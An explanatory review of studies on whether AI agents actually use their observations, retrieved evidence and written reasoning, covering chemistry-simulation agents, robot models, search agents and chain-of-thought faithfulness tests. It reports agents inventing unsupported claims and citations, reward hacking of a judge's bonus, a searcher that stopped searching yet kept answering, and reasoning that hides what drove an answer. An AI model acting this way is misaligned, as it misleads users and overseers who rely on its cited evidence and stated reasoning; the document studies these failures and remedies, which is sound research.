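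*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar failure step by step. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. They received the program's report either in full or as a table of contents, with the full report saved in a file they could open. They could also have the program write chosen values to a second file, with more digits than the report gives.

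In one example, the report gives a pH of 2.751, which is one of the four options. GPT-5.1 didn't open the report. It read 2.75065 in the file it had requested, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it, and answered with it. The table gives results for questions with numerical answers. In each cell, the first figure is for the full report and the second is for the table of contents.

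| Model | Computed the value | Saw it, if computed | Answered correctly, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53% → 55% | 99% → 85% | 94% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% → 63% | 97% → 91% | 95% → 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% → 80% | 96% → 91% | 99% → 89% |

With the table of contents, the three GPT models skipped the report in 42–60% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in about 10%. Overall accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. It didn't change measurably for GPT-5.4, which computed the right value more often. To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run under each condition. Accuracy was still 9.4 points lower with the table of contents.

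Telling the models to round correctly did not help. Telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, and they then answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the value. This failure is milder than ignoring evidence altogether, since the agent's own file also came from the simulation and contained the right number. It reduced accuracy because the questions required the report's precision. The study doesn't show what in the models' training led to the habit.

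### Robots that already know the task

The clearest link between recorded examples and neglected input comes from robots. Vision-language-action models, which learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The instruction corresponds to the question and the images to the evidence, so a robot can fail by ignoring either one.

In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, most scenes appear with only one task, so a model can tell what to do from the picture alone. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to ten robot models. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, did about as well on the tasks that involve picking up different objects. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell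 almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test without instructions on three models. All the tasks in Goal, one part of LIBERO, use the same scene, so a model can't tell from the picture which task to do.

| Model | With instructions, all tasks | Without instructions, all tasks | Without instructions, Goal tasks |
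|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

This is what you would expect if the models neglect instructions because the scene makes them redundant. The robots were then given new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the original one 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

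More varied demonstrations help only up to a point. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found that π0.5 failed in all 260 trials in which the instruction named a new place to put an object. After training on six tasks, including five new ones in familiar scenes, it succeeded in 28% of trials of the new tasks. When the training data also included the rest of LIBERO's 40 standard tasks, it succeeded in only 4%.

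Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since 2025. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives 84.6% for π0.5, and Guo and colleagues report 99.6% on selected tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they prompted but didn't fine-tune. A high score doesn't show that a robot would follow a new instruction in a familiar scene, because LIBERO-Plus mostly rewords instructions and changes how the scene looks.

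A robot can use its instruction and still reach for the wrong object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models by moving objects and by changing requests. When the request changed, three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the scene's original task. But π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training. These three had used the instruction to recall a location and ignored what the camera showed.

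Information about the object's new position was present in π0.5 and had some effect. The model's attention followed the moved object, although the arm usually went to the old place. The researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence movement, one through the image and one directly. In 200 trials with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object 29 times with both routes open, never with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked, so the standard tasks gave almost no sign that this route was directing the arm to remembered positions.

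## Does reinforcement learning teach agents to use observations or to do without them?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in imitation learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. A driving network that brakes only when its brake light is already on would keep crashing in training, and the crashes would teach it to respond to the road instead. But the reward usually depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't teach an agent to use observations that it can succeed without. In published experiments, some agents came to rely more on their observations, others less, and one stopped searching altogether.

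### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

Agents usually write some reasoning before each action. Developers often track the entropy of that reasoning during training, because a model that writes the same thing every time has probably stopped exploring. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can still vary between attempts after it has stopped depending on the task. They call this template collapse.

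Let *X* be everything the model has before it reasons, including the instructions and all observations so far, and let *Z* be the reasoning. Rearranging the definition of mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *X*), gives:

*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)

The total variety in the reasoning is the variety due to differences between inputs plus the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The usual entropy measures capture only the second part.

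Suppose an agent faces 64 equally likely puzzles, and compare three ways it might reason about them. The figures are in bits.

| Behaviour | Variety within one puzzle | Dependence on the puzzle | Total variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from four lines of reasoning specific to each puzzle | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Picks from the same four for every puzzle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks from the same 256 for every puzzle | 8 | 0 | 8 |

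Only the first agent's reasoning is related to the puzzle, but a developer who measured the variety within one puzzle could not tell the first two agents apart and would think the third was the most exploratory.

### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Summing probabilities over every possible text is impossible, so Wang and colleagues estimate the dependence from a batch of prompts. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its input, the prompt that produced it should usually give it the highest probability. Retrieval accuracy is the share of cases in which it does. Chance accuracy is 1/64, or 1.56%, with 64 prompts and 12.5% with eight, the batch size in their main experiments.

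A continuous version takes the log-probability of the reasoning under its own prompt, subtracts the log of its average probability under all the prompts, and divides by the number of tokens. The result is near zero when the prompts are interchangeable. Both measures reuse the training attempts and need no second model.

A high score shows only that the text reflects the prompt. If an agent copied out the map of each maze but always decided to walk right, its text would still be easy to match to its prompts.

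The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on seven kinds of task, including the Sokoban and FrozenLake puzzles. In the run they plot in detail, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, whereas the entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14.

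A correlation of 0.39 is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation in the runs' success rankings. Some of the runs also used a filter that raised both the measure and the success rate, which could produce part of the correlation. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful agent solved 45% of the puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of only 36%, while another solved 16% with a retrieval accuracy of 91%. Low retrieval accuracy is therefore a good reason to examine an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent performs badly.

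### When every attempt earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all the attempts earn similar rewards. For one prompt with *G* attempts, the part of the update that comes from the task is:

task gradient = (1/*G*) Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) ∇ log *p*(attempt *i* | prompt)

*R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *R̄* is the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. If every attempt fails, the task contributes nothing. More generally, the size of the task gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. For a pass-or-fail task, that standard deviation is 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

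Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Neither depends on the reward, so both keep changing the model even when the reward contributes nothing to the update. According to Wang and colleagues, these changes gradually erase the differences between the model's reasoning on different inputs.

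To check this, the researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient increased with reward variance from group to group, while the combined gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six. The paper is inconsistent about the group with the least variance. According to the main text, the task gradient nearly vanishes there, but according to a caption, it is substantial and carries almost no useful information.

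They then trained four separate agents on Sokoban, each on only a quarter of the prompts.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual-information proxy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success doesn't fall quite as steadily from top to bottom as the paper describes, because the last two rows have similar results. This is unsurprising, since both of those quarters had almost no reward variance. Because the researchers chose the training prompts, the experiment is better evidence that reward variance matters than a correlation would be. The drop in success is only weak evidence of template collapse, since on any theory an agent would learn little from prompts it always fails or always solves. The steady fall in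 the mutual-information proxy is more specific to template collapse.

There is less evidence that the KL and entropy terms cause the collapse. The KL penalty pulls the model towards an earlier version whose reasoning presumably did respond to the input, so it is not obvious why the penalty would make the reasoning stop responding. If these terms caused the collapse, weakening them should prevent it. But when Wang and colleagues varied the strength of both, entropy changed more than mutual information did, and the agents rarely reached both high mutual information and clearly better performance.

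### Training on the informative prompts

The proposed remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. The table shows some of the results, measured by each agent's best success rate during training. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go, and Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO.

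| Training | Task | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 3B | Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| PPO, 3B | FrozenLake | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| PPO, 3B | Countdown (arithmetic) | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| PPO, 7B | MetaMathQA (maths) | 84.0% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, 3B | FrozenLake | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Dr. GRPO, 3B | Sokoban | 12.1% | 11.7% |

The average across tasks improved in all 11 combinations of model, algorithm and input tested. The largest gain came when a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model played FrozenLake from images, and its success rate rose from 19.5% to 79%.

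The size of the gain is uncertain, because different tables in the paper list it as 8, 16 and 20 percentage points for 3-billion-parameter models on Sokoban. The filter also needs prompts that differ widely in reward variance. In another FrozenLake experiment with GRPO, the variance was similar across prompts, so filtering discarded useful data and success fell by 5 points. The filter's advantage disappeared when at least 80% of the movement in FrozenLake was random, because differences in reward then came mostly from luck.

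Nearly all of these models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were puzzles or short problems. It is unknown whether template collapse affects the much larger agents that companies sell.

### Retrieving evidence and answering from memory

Search agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the answer with the text the agent retrieved. A search agent writes a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. Developers commonly train these agents by rewarding only correct answers.

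In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical exam questions with access to clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. The agent had to list the claims behind each answer and cite a retrieved passage for each claim. They first trained it with SFT on 38,000 recorded runs, chosen for having correct answers and passages that supported the claims. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, rewarding only correct answers.

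During training, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counted as fabricated if it had no citation, even if it was true, or if GPT-5.5 judged that none of its cited passages supported it. Physicians who checked 300 cited claims agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of them. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of fabricated claims also rose, from 15.2% to 30.5%.

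In one example, the agent correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It also claimed that drugs like empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial it had never retrieved. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The reward could not discourage this error, because the recommendation was right.

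An agent could invent its justification and still base its answer on the passages. To test whether answers depended on the passages, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with ones from other questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing. The table gives accuracy in each case. The last row is for an agent whose training reward also depended on the cited evidence.

| Training | Retrieved passages | Unrelated passages | No passages |
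|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| SFT, then reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| SFT, then reward for supported correct answers | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

Unrelated passages lowered the agent's score by 8.4 points before reinforcement learning and by 5.2 points after training on correct answers alone. The paper concludes that this agent largely ignores its evidence, but the change is fairly small for a test of 800 questions. The drop with no passages shrank more clearly, from 11.8 points to 6.8. These drops are approximate because the figures in the first column match the averages for the full benchmarks, not just the 800 questions.

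Accuracy without passages, shown in the last column, rose by almost ten points, twice the gain with passages. The geometry models trained with GRPO still needed their diagrams afterwards, but this agent mostly became better at answering medical questions without the passages. Many exam questions are about facts that a language model has already learned, so rewarding correct answers did little to teach the agent to read the passages.

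### Paying only for supported answers

The third row of the table comes from what Chen and colleagues call a faithfulness-gated reward:

reward = *correct* × *gate* + 0.5 × *support* + 0.2 × *relevance* − 0.1 × *searches*

A small language model, separate from the one used in the evaluation, estimates the probability that the cited passages support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, *gate* is 1 and *support* is the average score. Otherwise, *gate* is 0 and *support* is −0.5. *Relevance* is the share of searches that returned something related to the query, and *searches* is the fraction of the search allowance that the agent used.

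Without the last two terms, the reward is 1.45 for a correct answer with an average support of 0.9, 0.45 for a wrong answer with the same support, and −0.25 for a correct answer with a single unsupported claim. The agent therefore earns more for a well-supported wrong answer than for a correct guess with invented reasons.

With this reward, fabrication fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at 75.1%. Keeping the support bonus but removing the gate left fabrication at 12.8%. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) instead lets its search agents earn the bonus for cited evidence only when their answer is correct.

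The support model checks whether a passage agrees with a claim, so an agent could pass by deciding from memory and then finding a passage that agrees. The replacement test suggests that the gated agent didn't only do this, since its score fell by 16.6 points when its passages were replaced with unrelated ones. But its greater dependence on passages also made it less accurate than before reinforcement learning when the search returned nothing useful.

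Someone who looked only at an average score would have missed the original problem. GPT-5.5 also rated the answers on five qualities, and the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 after training on correct answers alone. The rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the drop.

### Does the reasoning follow the retrieved text?

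Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured whether each agent's search queries followed from its reasoning, whether its next piece of reasoning used the retrieved passages, and whether its final answer followed from its last piece of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the use of passages. The table gives results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. All four agents were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final answer, and one was also rewarded for correct formatting.

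| Agent | Exactly correct answers | Reasoning that used the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7B) | 43.3% | 56.4% |
| Search-R1 (7B) with format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| ReSearch (7B) | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| DeSA (7B) | 42.4% | 16.0% |

Agents with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in how well their reasoning reflected what they had read. But the measure covers only what an agent writes down. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often issued another query without commenting on the passages, though it may still have used them to choose that query. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure the agents before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the training caused the low scores.

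Their remedy, VERITAS, adds a small bonus when a judge model classifies the reasoning as having used the passages. To reduce the computation this requires, they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate a larger model's judgements. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning that used the passages rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same small judge supplied both the training bonus and the final scores, so some of the gain in passage use may come from learning to produce reasoning that this judge scores highly.

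An experiment with the timing of the bonus supports that suspicion. When the bonus applied from the start of training, the score for using passages reached 76.6%, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, earning a reward without doing what the reward was for. They got better answers by training on correctness alone for one pass through the data and then phasing in the bonus.

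Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, do without a judge during training. They compute the probability of the agent's next step, meaning its reasoning and its next query, with the latest passages visible and again with those passages hidden from the model's attention:

evidence score = (1/*m*) [log *p*(step | passages visible) − log *p*(step | passages hidden)]

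Here *m* is the number of tokens in the step. This is a removal test run during training, and it rewards the agent for steps that the passages made more likely. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Reward | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 18.6% | 12.4% | 0.336 |
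| Evidence score | 43.8% | 31.7% | 0.393 |
| Both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |

Rewarding the agent only for depending on the passages made it more responsive to all of them, including unhelpful ones. The reward for correct answers taught it which passages to use. So a reward for correct answers can encourage good use of evidence, as long as something else keeps the agent reading the passages.

Guo and colleagues also tracked an agent during training whose reward measured its progress towards the correct answer at each turn. A language model labelled the agent's runs, and the share that relied on prior knowledge instead of retrieved text rose as training went on, even among runs that ended in a correct answer.

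### Agents that stop searching and agents that always search

The most extreme failure appears in *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents divide the work. In one version, the searcher was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based on the final answer. At step 300, 99.5% of runs included a search. By step 400, none did, but the system still wrote its reports and answers. In the final test, it completed 20,000 runs without searching and gave an answer in 99% of them.

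A developer watching the scores would have noticed this, because exactly correct answers fell from 26.0% at step 300 to 21.8% at step 400 and 19.2% at step 500. A developer watching only the completion rate would have seen an improvement, because the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 78.8% at step 200 to 99.3% at step 400. If unfinished runs were scored as wrong, about 39% of the answers it gave were correct at step 200 and about 22% at step 400. Searching improved the answers but may also have kept some runs from finishing, so training could have discouraged it. The study did not isolate the cause.

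In contrast, *AdaSearch* (2025) found that the published version of Search-R1, trained with the same kind of reward for correct answers, searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory. It also answered more questions correctly than a model trained by reinforcement learning without search, so retrieval was clearly useful.

An experiment with knowledge graphs offers some further evidence that reinforcement learning improves retrieval, although retrieving evidence is only the first step towards using it. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France". In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how completely their agent retrieved the triples needed to support an answer. Reinforcement learning without a reward for these triples raised the share retrieved from 70.6% to 72.9% on one benchmark and from 49.9% to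 51.4% on another. That training still rewarded the agent partly for retrieving facts that contained the correct answer, so it had a direct reason to search. Adding a reward for each supporting triple raised the shares much further, to 78.3% and 58.6%, and also improved the answers.

Other agents have the opposite problem and trust retrieved text too readily. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) cites evaluations in which models adopted false statements from retrieved text although they knew the right answer. The paper's method trains a model to fall back on its own knowledge when the text is misleading, and it did 22.9% better than ordinary GRPO on documents with false information. Ordinary GRPO had evidently not taught those models to disregard documents.

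By contrast, *GRACE* (2026) reports a small decline in how faithfully a model reasoned from supplied text. GRPO with a reward for the task alone improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers about the text, but the share of its reasoning steps that were faithful to the text fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. A second judge found a similar drop. A reward for faithful steps reversed the decline and produced slightly better answers.

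In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared reward methods under matched conditions on three base models. In most settings, the simplest reward for correct answers did at least as well as rewards for intermediate steps. This is a fair reason to doubt the accuracy gains that individual papers report for their own methods. It doesn't show whether the models relied on their evidence, since accuracy can rise while claims become less supported, as happened with the medical agent.

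The results are probably mixed because the agents differed in how much they already knew about their training questions. The medical agent could earn more reward by guessing, whereas an agent that has to find obscure facts earns little that way. None of these studies tested this explanation by training the same agent on familiar and unfamiliar questions and applying a replacement test before and after.

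Developers can write training questions that require evidence to answer. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), half of the 10,000 training examples have documents that contradict common knowledge, so a model that answers from memory gets them wrong. If the questions are already fixed, an added reward can have some of the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a model judge whether the context supported each answer, even if the answer seemed false. Adding that judgement to the reward for correct answers substantially improved performance on a separate test with counterfactual documents, but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary questions.

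## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model wrote?

A search agent retrieves evidence, but a model that reasons before answering also writes some of its own. Developers and users read this reasoning, or chain of thought, to find out how the model reached its answer, but it can mislead them in two ways. The answer may not depend on the reasoning, so the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. Or the reasoning may omit something the answer did depend on.

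A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it wrote, or the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. Either failure can happen without the other. Suppose a maths problem comes with a remark that a professor guessed 48. One model recalls the answer immediately, then writes a correct solution that plays no part in its answer. Another adjusts a number in its working so that the total comes to 48, then uses that total as its answer. The second model's answer depends on its reasoning, but a reader wouldn't learn that the professor's guess influenced it. Researchers use the word faithfulness both for whether the answer depends on the reasoning and for whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, but most tests measure only the dependence. Template collapse is a different problem in which the reasoning itself no longer depends on the input.

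### Disturbing the reasoning

As with documents, researchers can change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant. In one question, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four TVs from 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%.

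The table applies five tests to this example. Lanham and colleagues used the first three.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Sign that the answer depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Keep only "30% of Huhulians own at least one TV" | The model no longer chooses 7.2% |
| Inserting a mistake | Change 24% to 20% and let the model continue | The model chooses another option |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | Accuracy falls to its level without reasoning |
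| Removing one step | Delete only the multiplication | The model no longer chooses 7.2% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Begin with an argument that 24% of all Huhulians have four TVs | The model chooses 24% |

In the mistake test, the false 20% changed the model's answer. The model continued from it and calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

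How much the model's answers depended on its reasoning varied greatly across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Adding filler text instead of reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning came from the content of the text and not merely from the extra computation. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones did.

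*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used counterfactual reasoning to test 12 open reasoning models. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, and the researchers placed it at the start of the model's own reasoning. To pass, a model had to give an answer that matched its reasoning, unless it explained why it had changed course. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's further reasoning or its answer.

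About half of the outputs (49.7%) failed, mostly because they were inconsistent. For example, a model might read the argument for an answer of 24% and then answer 7.2% without comment. Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%).

As published, the formula for this score counts some good behaviour as failure. A model that pointed out the flaw and returned to 7.2% would fail, because its conclusion and answer would both match the original. Inconsistency was also comparatively rare without a planted argument, so the 49.7% does not estimate how often ordinary reasoning misleads readers.

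### Signs that training weakens the link

Han and colleagues also compared public versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. The table shows how often each version passed.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

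Reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the pass rate by 14 percentage points in MiMo and by 10 in Olmo. The effect of SFT on Olmo is less clear because the test excludes problems on which the model already agreed with the planted argument. This exclusion left 42% of the problems for the pretrained version and 70% for the SFT version.

Han and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because SFT trains the model on the whole text, while reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer and its format. A model that silently recovers from a bad step therefore still gets the full reward. But reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's pass rate, so it doesn't always weaken the link between the reasoning and the answer. With only one released model for each recipe, the comparison can't show what caused the drop.

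An earlier study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024), found that models' answers depended less on their reasoning after SFT, on average across four datasets. The study fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and maths questions, and only the maths answers included reasoning. Its tests included cutting the reasoning short and replacing it with filler. You would expect this decline from training a model to answer straight away. The fine-tuned Llama model also often wrote poor reasoning, and ignoring poor reasoning is not necessarily a fault.

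A similar change can occur in vision-language models during reinforcement learning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on counting and spatial questions. Another model judged whether each answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning. As training went on, accuracy rose but the answers generally became less consistent with the reasoning, even with ordinary prompts. Repeated runs sometimes differed from each other more than runs on different datasets did, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

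An answer that differs from the conclusion stated in the model's reasoning is strong evidence that the answer did not come from that conclusion. Agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that it did, because a model could arrive at an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it.

### Rewarding consistency

To stop the decline, Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer only if the judge also found it consistent with the reasoning. This kept the answers consistent with the reasoning, but the resulting models tended to rely too heavily on misleading text in the prompt.

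As a separate remedy for misleading text, the researchers added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the training questions, and half of these additions were wrong. On its own, this taught the model to write its own description of the picture and to resist false captions much better. When they combined it with the consistency reward, training became unstable and the model began to copy the added text.

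In one example, a caption falsely described the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery sticks. The model trained only with the added text described orange, cylindrical items and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both remedies repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks", so its answer agreed with its reasoning, but neither reflected the picture.

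Zhao and colleagues think copying became an easy way to earn the reward. Whenever the added text was right, repeating it produced a correct answer with matching reasoning. Rewarding a model for following its own text can thus make it rely less on other evidence, in this case the image.

### Models that depend on their steps

Other studies have found strong dependence in models that had extensive fine-tuning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. They define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share that lead to the original answer on their own. They combine the two into one score:

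score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score near 1 means that nearly every sentence matters and none is enough by itself. The table gives results for labelling reviews as positive or negative and for solving school maths problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
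| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their steps, which seems to contradict Han and colleagues. But the o4-mini figures are suspicious. The sufficiency prompt contains the whole review and one sentence of reasoning, yet o4-mini matched the original label only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match it about half the time. A plausible explanation is that the answer-extraction program failed to parse many replies and counted them as changed answers, which would also inflate necessity. Earlier in the study, correcting a similar error in how the program parsed answers about news topics reduced the necessity for Claude Opus from 73% to 3.5%.

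The DeepSeek results are more believable, but they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then made the distilled models by fine-tuning smaller models on text R1 wrote, without using reinforcement learning on them.

Low necessity doesn't prove that reasoning is decorative either. If the text contains two complete routes to the answer, removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact, so necessity can be zero. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes, which is absurd for a simple review. However, 1,000 is the maximum under their own inequality, so two routes would be enough.

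A puzzle with a known right answer at every step gives clearer evidence. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 open models track four letters through a series of swaps between numbered boxes and write out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Suppose the true arrangement is ABCD, the edited text gives CBAD, and the next instruction is to swap the first two boxes. A model that uses the text will write BCAD, and one that tracked the letters in some other way will write BACD.

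Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters followed the edit through to the answer 16–18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97–100% of the time. The rate also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Much of this increase reflects skill, since a model has to be able to carry out the swaps to carry a wrong arrangement forward. The correlation between following the edit and writing correct steps was 0.99 across all 25 models. Skill doesn't explain everything, though, because the smallest Qwen3 models still followed the edit only 39–44% of the time on problems where their own unedited steps had been correct up to that point.

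Fine-tuning made little difference to Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, whose pretrained and fine-tuned versions differed by less than 3 percentage points on those problems. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's dependence on its written reasoning. But the puzzle makes weaker dependence unlikely, because without written steps even the largest models did no better than chance once there were four or more swaps. Xin also ran the fine-tuned Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off, so the result may not apply to their longer reasoning.

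### Easy and hard problems

Models also depend more on their reasoning when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. When they changed numbers or operations, the model ended with a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic problems.

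The type of problem can't explain all of this variation. Across 29 subjects in MMLU, all with the same four-option format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

Any disturbance might cause a model that was already close to failing to give a wrong answer, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model followed the altered step. Automatic scoring also exaggerated the trend. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, automatic scoring labeled 44% of continuations as errors that the model had carried forward, but human annotators labeled only 24% that way. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the trend was still present.

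Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning. Differences in task difficulty may explain why Xin's results differ. Larger models can answer more school science questions without written steps, but none of Xin's models could follow four swaps without them. On problems with only two swaps, the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen3 models without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. Even larger models may also need written steps less on longer problems.

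### Why the tests disagree

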